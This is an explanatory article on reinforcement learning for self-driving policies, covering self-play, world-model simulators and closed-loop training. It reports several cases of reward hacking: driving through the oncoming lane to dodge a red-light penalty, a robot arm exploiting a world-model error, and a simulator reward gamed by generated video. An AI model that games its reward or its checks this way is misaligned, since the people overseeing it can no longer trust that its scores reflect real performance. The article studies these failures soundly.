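A richer reward did better on nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives. Jaeger and colleagues added terms for time to collision, comfort and speed to the reward instead of multiplying by them, and doubled the training data to a billion samples. The score in reactive traffic rose from 90.6 to 93.1. Cars in nuPlan start at the human driver's speed, so a policy can't begin by standing still, and one that stops may be hit by replayed traffic. In preliminary CARLA experiments, the same additive reward made performance worse. Whether shaping does harm therefore depends partly on how easily the policy can learn to stand still.

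CaRL receives the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images. Its two main failures in CARLA are missed motorway exits and crashes in which a car running a red light hits it from behind.

### Three million kilometres among copies

In self-play, one policy controls many of the cars in a scene, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves. The best-known example is Gigaflow, a 2025 system that drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026).

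That is about 3.5 times the distance between police-reported crashes in the United States. But Gigaflow drove among copies of itself, which had learned to anticipate its behaviour, while human drivers have to deal with strangers. Gigaflow also did well in CARLA's own traffic, with driving scores of 92 to 99 on three benchmarks.

Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, trained similar policies on a detailed map of their city, where they hope to use one in a real car. Their agents earn 0.25 for each waypoint, along with small rewards for staying near the lane centre and driving in the right direction. A collision at speed $v$, in metres per second, gives

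$$-C\,(1+0.1\,v),$$

with $C$ drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each agent. At the highest setting, a collision at 2 m/s costs 1.2 points and one at 10 m/s costs 2. If $C$ is at least 0.5, the collision also ends that agent's run. The policy receives its own $C$ as an input, so the same network can drive cautiously or recklessly.

Agents with a penalty coefficient $C$ below 0.1 were involved in 49% of vehicle collisions, though they would appear in only 19% of pairs if $C$ is uniformly distributed and agents meet at random. For road edges, however, raising the coefficient above 0.25 made no further difference, because leaving the road was already clearly a bad choice.

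The simulator generated experience quickly enough to make up for the rarity of some events. The team's better-performing Transformer model trained on 57 years of driving in eight to ten days on one graphics processor. That is roughly 18 billion steps, about 60 times CaRL's 300 million samples. The simulator is this fast because it represents the world as boxes and lines instead of images.

### What self-play did not teach

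On CARLA's standard test routes, the Tartu Transformer scored 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Most of the points the Tartu Transformer lost were for breaking traffic rules and for leaving the road or the route. Gigaflow had slightly more collisions with other vehicles, so those collisions don't explain the gap.

The training simulator drew each red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalized cars for touching it. Some policies learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues found this reward hacking in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. The other 84% occurred because CARLA, unlike the training simulator, also counts a violation if the light turns red after the car crosses the line but before it has fully entered the junction.

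The simulator gave no reward for obeying stop signs, and the policy did not learn to obey them. In 62% of 117 inspected violations, the car had no need to give way to anyone. In another 24%, it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it created a dangerous situation. A collision penalty can teach a car to avoid other vehicles, but it gives the car no reason to stop at an empty junction.

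To study right of way, the team set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, timed so that they would collide if neither adjusted its speed. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one case.

Two copies of a policy can settle on any convention that works for both, but a human driver on the main road would usually expect the other car to wait. The same reliance on cooperation appeared in CARLA, where the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car and met oncoming traffic. Both vehicles stopped in time, but neither moved out of the way, and the drive ended in a standstill.

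The policy showed a similar gap with pedestrians. It stopped for people waiting at a crossing in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking, the policy usually passed behind them, but in 15% of cases it drove across in front of them. An agent rewarded for progress and penalized only for contact gains little by stopping for someone it can drive around.

The policy followed some driving conventions. In 127 of the 128 scenarios that began in the wrong lane for a turn, it changed lanes before turning, perhaps because its lane and direction rewards were enough to teach this.

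Sisask and colleagues varied the vehicle's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training, without giving the policy the values. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little.

The Tartu result may understate what self-play can do, because its models had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) report much stronger results from a system built at the company Applied Intuition. They argue that Gigaflow's maps were too artificial and its traffic too uniform. TerraZero trains on real road layouts and mixes the learning agents with rule-based vehicles, jaywalking pedestrians, construction zones and crashed cars.

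It also penalizes traffic violations directly and breaks the symmetry of self-play by training with a population of agents. A single policy, trained without human demonstrations, ranked first on both a standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, which covers rarer and more interactive situations. The policy also learned to drive on the left without explicit instruction. These tests were simulated, and the policy had exact information about the surrounding objects.

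### From object lists to camera images

A policy for a real car has to work from the car's sensors. Rowe and colleagues addressed this with Gigapixel, a fast simulator that draws the view from each car, using simple boxes for vehicles and thin strips for lane lines.

Reinforcement learning would take too much compute for a large camera-based network, so only a small teacher with 2.7 million parameters, which sees exact positions instead of images, learns from the reward. After 25 billion steps of self-play, the teacher supervises a camera-based student using DAgger. The student drives, and the teacher supplies the path it would have taken from every situation the student reaches. This gives the student more information than a score for a bad path would, because it shows a good one. In a test with a small network, DAgger reached a score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement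 learning from the same images.

Moving to real camera images took another stage. Rowe and colleagues paired real images with Gigapixel drawings of the same scenes, then trained the vision part of the network to produce similar internal features for both while freezing the part that plans the path. On HUGSIM, a version that outputs a single path scored 33.2. It scored 18.5 without the feature matching, and 15.8 when the planning part was also free to change.

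The comparison with imitation learning uses two versions of a planner called DrivoR. One outputs a single path, and the other proposes 64 paths and picks the one with the highest predicted PDMS.

| Planner | HUGSIM, all levels | HUGSIM, extreme level | EPDMS on navhard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single path, imitation | 20.7 | 25.8 | 25.5 |
| Single path, self-play | 33.2 | 24.6 | 29.5 |
| 64 paths, imitation | 35.7 | 32.5 | 48.3 |
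| 64 paths, self-play | 38.5 | 21.6 | 50.1 |

Self-play raised the overall score in both cases, with a much larger gain for the simpler planner. Only part of the gain came from having copies of the policy drive the other cars. For the single-path planner, copying the teacher in Gigapixel without letting the student drive produced a HUGSIM score of 18.6. Letting the student drive one car among replayed traffic raised the score to 30.1, and putting it in control of every car added another 3.1 points.

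The transfer to real images also made the single-path planner worse at avoiding collisions in ordinary scenes. On the first stage of navhard, its no-collision subscore was 96.1 after imitation and 90.2 after self-play. In the second stage, where a policy has to recover from mistakes, the subscore was slightly higher after self-play. The 64-path planner scored higher than its imitation-trained counterpart in both stages.

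The 64-path planner scored 11 points lower after self-play on HUGSIM's extreme level, where other vehicles attack it. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation-trained planner tends to drive fast and sometimes outruns the attackers, while the self-play version yields and often gets stuck. Yielding works between copies of the planner because the other car then drives on, but an attacker may not. Across the whole benchmark, the self-play planner's collisions averaged 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitation-trained planner, a difference that the driving score does not show.

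Some information never reaches the student. Gigapixel's boxes can't represent debris, bad weather or unusual lighting. The teacher may also brake for a pedestrian hidden from the student's camera, and the student then has to copy the braking without seeing the reason for it.

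## Training by repeated interaction with a generated driving world

AD-R1 and DreamerAD evaluate one finished plan per scene. A video world model can also serve as a full simulator, like CARLA. The model generates the next camera images, the policy plans again from those images, and the cycle continues until the drive ends. The policy then faces the consequences of its own decisions, but it also relies on generated images, which may be wrong.

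### One plan or many decisions

Suppose a parked van starts to pull out ahead of the car. A policy trained on single plans observes the van once and then follows a fixed path for four seconds. If the world model predicts that the van will stop halfway across the lane, the plan may earn a collision penalty, even though most drivers would have braked after the first second. In closed-loop training, the policy follows only the start of its plan, observes the van halfway out and plans again, so the reward also depends on how it responds to what the van does.

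*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) runs a planner inside a generative world model and lets it replan every 0.53 seconds. It compares a released policy with two versions refined on rewards for single trajectories. In events where closed-loop outcomes differed, the trajectory score did not predict which policy would do better, while a score for the whole rollout mostly did. Both refined versions began their plans faster than the car was travelling. An initial increase of, say, 0.5 m/s matters little in a single plan, but if the policy repeats it every time it replans, the car could be going 4 m/s faster after four seconds.

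Simulators that reconstruct a recorded street in 3D also allow replanning, but *X-World* (2026) notes that they cannot handle large lane changes or routes that differ completely from the recorded drive. A generative model can fill in views that no camera recorded.

Closed-loop training doesn't have to use a reward. In *RoaD* (2025), the policy drives with expert guidance towards good behaviour, then learns to imitate the resulting drives. This takes far less data than reinforcement learning. The simulator in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) generates both the images and the action the policy should have taken, based on human driving. Policies trained this way steer real cars in driver-assistance products, so generated images can be good enough to teach steering. However, that work did not cover speed control, and keeping to a lane rarely depends on predicting whether another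 driver will brake.

### How one wrong frame affects later decisions

The Chinese carmaker XPENG had trouble with inconsistent scenes in X-World 1.0, its first video simulator. Bridge supports moved between two passes through the same junction, according to IT之家's *小鹏图灵世界模型 X-World 完成重要升级，推出构建虚拟城市能力等*, a Chinese news report from November 2026. When developers changed only the weather in a scene, the traffic light also moved and turned green at a different time.

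The following invented example traces such an error through a rollout. The true light stays red throughout.

| Time | Images the policy receives | Policy's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | recorded images, light red | brake |
| 0.5 s | generated images, light wrongly green | stop braking |
| 1.0 s | light still green, junction closer | accelerate |
| 2.0 s | the car is entering the junction | continue |

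The world model generates each frame from earlier ones, so the mistaken green light persists for the rest of the rollout. A fixed braking plan would have been set in full before the error appeared, so the wrong light could have changed the plan's score but not the car's path.

The effect on training depends on where the reward comes from. If the simulator records a light as red but the images show it as green, a reward based on the records penalizes the policy for driving through, and the policy may learn to distrust green lights. A reward based on the images gives no penalty, and what the policy learns about green lights is correct. A pedestrian who vanishes partway through the rollout is worse when the reward comes from the images, because the policy decided to keep going while the pedestrian was still visible, and training reinforces that decision.

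Longer rollouts are more likely to contain errors. If each half-second of generated video has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, about 8% of four-second rollouts and 45% of 30-second rollouts will contain at least one. A policy that replans can sometimes recover from a mistake in its own driving, but it has no independent view of the scene to check the video against.

### Xiaomi's simulator

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a November technical report from the Chinese electronics and car company Xiaomi, describes closed-loop training in which the policy receives generated images but its reward comes from geometry.

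The policy starts as an existing planner that turns images, past motion and the car's state into a trajectory. Xiaomi's team added a policy head, which outputs a distribution over trajectories, and a value head, which estimates future reward. A tracking controller and a simple vehicle model compute where the car would actually go when following a trajectory from the policy. The world model receives the resulting position, a detailed map, the positions of obstacles and the first frame of the scene, and generates the next images for the policy.

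Training uses PPO. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, $V(s_t)$ for the value head's estimate and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, each step has a prediction error

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

The advantage of an action adds up this error and later ones, giving less weight to those further in the future:

$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the rollout, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weights fall. Suppose the value head predicts 6 more points before a bad lane change and 2 after it, and the step earns 0.5. With $\gamma=0.99$, the error is $0.5+1.98-6=-3.52$. The lane change gets this negative signal even if the collision happens two seconds later. GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole plan, so it cannot separate the lane change from correct braking earlier in the drive.

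The reward uses the car's position, the lane markings and the outlines of obstacles. A collision gives −1 whenever the car's outline overlaps an obstacle, and leaving the road by a wide margin also gives −1. Other terms cover progress, comfort and how many of the car's corners are on drivable ground. The term for near misses depends on the shortest time to collision, $t_{\min}$, in seconds:

$$r_{\mathrm{TTC}}=-\max\!\left(0,\ \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{3.0-t_{\min}}{1.5}\right)\right).$$

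It is 0 at three seconds or more, −0.5 at 2.25 seconds and −1 at 1.5 seconds or less. The report does not give the weights of the terms.

Like ExploreVLA's safety score, this reward still counts a collision if the pedestrian vanishes from the generated images. But Xiaomi's policy uses those images to drive, so it would be penalized for hitting a pedestrian who was missing from its input. The method also needs the positions of all obstacles, which video alone does not provide.

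The team trained on NAVSIM's training and validation scenes and tested on 1,000 of its test scenes, using the same simulator.

| Policy | Collision rate | Success rate | Minimum time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 1.4% | 80.3% | 0.504 s | 81.0% |
| ST-JEPA | 1.2% | 95.2% | 0.614 s | 84.7% |
| Xiaomi's refined policy | 0.4% | 96.3% | 0.740 s | 84.5% |

The refined policy collided in 4 scenes and ST-JEPA in 12. If both were equally likely to collide, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. The refined policy's success rate is 16 points above DrivoR's but only 1.1 points above ST-JEPA's. The report cites both planners as the basis for its own but does not specify which one supplied the starting network.

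The times to collision are surprisingly short. If they are averages of the lowest value in each scene, that value was below 1.5 seconds in more than half of the refined policy's scenes. The near-miss term is at its maximum below 1.5 seconds, so at a given moment it is the same for a margin of 0.5 seconds as for one of 0.7.

Other traffic probably does not react to the car. In one of Xiaomi's examples, the car driven by the ST-JEPA policy waits behind a stopped vehicle, and another vehicle hits the car from behind. Most real drivers would have stopped. NAVSIM would not count this collision against the policy, but Xiaomi's reward penalizes any overlap, so it could train the policy to avoid waiting in queues. The refined policy drives around the stopped vehicle, which may be good driving or partly a response to traffic that never brakes.

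Testing on unseen scenes shows that the policy did not just memorise its training scenes. The policy could still depend on peculiarities of the generated images, since those are present in both training and testing. The report also gives a PDMS of 95.3 on NAVSIM's real images, but this is for a separate planner that uses the world model's internal features and had no closed-loop training.

There is some evidence that the simulator can rank policies. Xiaomi compared six versions of its driving policy in simulation and in real vehicles, and reports that the rankings matched on two faults, hazardous lane changes and late braking. The correlations had magnitudes of 0.88 and 0.84. With six policies, the 95% confidence interval for the larger correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. A simulator that ranks ordinary policies correctly may also be less reliable for a policy trained to score well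 in it.

### RoXDrive and XPENG's in-house training

RoXDrive, a research system from 2026, trains a driving policy in closed loop while its world model stays frozen. Its reward covers safety, progress, comfort and staying centred in the lane, according to *X-World 1.6* (2026), XPENG's November report on its upgraded simulator. Because the world model doesn't change, a higher reward reflects a change in the policy, but any error the policy can exploit also remains throughout training. *X-World 1.6* cites RoXDrive for its method and gives no driving results for it.

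XPENG (2026) reports that the company's own, separate training was already using its first simulator for online reinforcement learning in April. The November report adds that training with the new version has run from start to finish, and that internal road testers noticed improvements in the resulting policy. It gives no road measurements or details of the reward. Testers' impressions are weak evidence about collisions, because even a much worse policy could complete a test period without a collision.

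*X-World 1.6* reports measurements of the simulator. One test measures the distance between the endpoints of a policy's plans when it is given real video and generated video of the same scene. The average distance was 20.9% smaller than with version 1.0, but the paper gives only this relative change, so the remaining distance could still be large. Reviewers also checked whether closed-loop simulations reproduced known driving failures. Version 1.6 did better in 19% of cases, about as well in 77.4% and worse in 3.6%, but "about as well" includes any failure that neither version reproduced.

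Version 1.6 can use a 3D reconstruction or reference images to keep buildings and road structures in place, which addresses the moving bridge supports. It can generate more than 30 seconds of video, but may fail to restore objects that have been out of view for a long time. A cyclist hidden behind a lorry might not reappear, in which case an image-based reward would not penalize a policy that forgot about the cyclist.

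Computation also limits this training, since the policy has to wait for each new set of images. When 12 rollouts shared four processors in XPENG's test, each waited a median of 8.7 seconds for the next images from its seven cameras.

### Realistic images and correct behaviour

Yang and colleagues point out in their survey that realistic images do not guarantee correct behaviour. Even in a sharp, natural-looking video, the car may keep rolling after the policy has braked.

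*Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026) compares world models built on twelve autoencoders, the components that compress frames into latents and turn them back into images. Wan 2.2 reconstructed ordinary video best by far, but the world model built on it produced the second-worst driving rollouts.

The study also tested whether rollouts follow the policy's commands. It estimated the car's actions from the generated video and compared them with the commands the model had received, then with commands from 48 frames away, which it had not. If the model ignored its commands, the estimates would match both sets equally well. For three autoencoders, including Wan 2.2, the difference in $R^2$ was only 0.04 to 0.14 in driving, because the videos mostly reproduced ordinary forward travel.

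Xiaomi and XPENG both use Wan 2.2's autoencoder. Their simulators receive more detailed information about the car's motion and surroundings, so they may follow commands much better. XPENG also used reinforcement learning to improve its simulator, rewarding video that matched the commanded motion. This reward alone led to reward hacking, but adding a reward for visual quality made training more stable.

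### A frozen model and a changing policy

A world model can become less accurate for a policy even if nothing in the model changes. Let $e(s,a)$ be its error for action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ takes that action there. The average error during training is

$$\bar e(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a).$$

Freezing the model holds $e$ constant, but training the policy changes $d_\pi$. Suppose the model mispredicts 1% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the policy's cases are unfamiliar at first, the average error is 1.6%. If training raises that share to 20%, the average error rises to 6.8%. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) gives driving on sidewalks as an example of something driving models predict poorly because their training data rarely contain it.

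Exploitation makes this worse by drawing the policy towards the model's errors. Repeated interaction also lengthens the task, so the model's one-step errors must be smaller for the task to stay within the safe horizon.

One remedy is to run the new policy in the real environment, record what happens, and retrain the world model on the recordings. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *World-VLA-Loop* with a robot arm that had to place a cup on a plate and push a cube into a dustpan.

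### Retraining the model with a robot arm

Liu and colleagues' world model generates video of a robot arm attempting a task and predicts whether the attempt has succeeded. They first trained it on 35,000 simulated attempts, then adapted it to each new task with about 50 successes and 50 failures. Many of the failures were near-successes, with the gripper only slightly out of place. Earlier video models often wrongly showed such attempts succeeding.

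The policy then practised in the generated world, where only the first frame of each attempt was real. GRPO compared groups of eight attempts, using the world model's predictions of success as the reward. Afterwards, Liu and colleagues ran the policy on the real robot, added its successes and failures to the data, and retrained the world model for a second round.

| Policy | Cup placed on plate | Cube pushed into dustpan |
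|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| After the first round | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| After the second round | 50.0% | 53.3% |

Each figure comes from 30 attempts on the real robot. Across both tasks, successes rose from 12 of 60 to 23 and then 31. The total improvement is too large to plausibly be due to chance, though the increase from 23 to 31 could be. The comparison between rounds is well controlled in one respect, because both policies started from the same imitation-trained network and the second was not just the first with more training.

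In the first round, the policy also exploited an error in the world model. In the pushing task, it learned to move the gripper in front of the cube, because the model did not represent the positions accurately enough for this to register as a failure. The real robot's attempts exposed the error, and the policy trained in the updated model pushed more precisely.

Including near-successes raised the share of real-robot test attempts for which the generated video showed the right outcome from 54% to 90%. Failures also helped AD-R1's world model, but those came from a fixed program, whereas Liu and colleagues' updates contained the policy's own mistakes.

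Video quality got much worse after about 300 frames, so Liu and colleagues did not test longer tasks. The generated success rewards matched real outcomes in only 78% of pushing attempts.

### When the missing data are crashes

Failures are easier to collect with a robot arm than with a car. The imitation-trained policy failed 26 of its 30 attempts at placing the cup, so 50 failures would take about 58 attempts, and someone could put the cup back after each one. At the San Francisco ridehail rate of one crash per 24,800 km, 50 crashes would take 1.24 million km of driving, and each major update of the policy would require a new set.

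Crash data from older policies or human drivers can only partly replace data from the new policy, because it may not include the new policy's mistakes. For example, a policy may learn to pull out in front of vans because the world model always predicts that they will brake. Only recordings of what vans do when a car pulls out this way can correct the prediction.

A safety driver makes road testing possible but also prevents the collisions that would be most useful for training the model. If the driver brakes just before a collision, the recording shows a near miss. A model trained on many such recordings could learn that dangerous approaches usually end safely, unless the training data mark the intervention and record the braking as a separate action.

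Ordinary drives with the new policy can still correct many other errors. They show how the street looks from the policy's usual position in the lane and how other drivers respond to its speed and merging. These recordings should make routine forecasts more reliable, and the team can collect them without causing an accident. Simulated driving is much easier to collect, but it cannot provide the missing evidence. Baidu says its new simulator, Apollo World, can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, and that it already uses the simulator to train its robotaxis, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). If the simulator generates the wrong reactions from vans, simulating more kilometres will repeat the error.

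Developers have to get crash data from programmed simulators, other synthetic data or public accident footage. Xiaomi's team used all three, including CARLA drives in which they disturbed the behaviour of the car or a nearby vehicle. These sources supplied about 78,000 of the 12.6 million clips, or 0.6%. The final training stage, which produced the fast model used for closed-loop simulation, left them out and used only selected driving and robot recordings. Xiaomi's published example of a realistic rear-end collision comes from the model before that stage, and its report includes no test of whether the final model predicts crashes as well as the earlier one.
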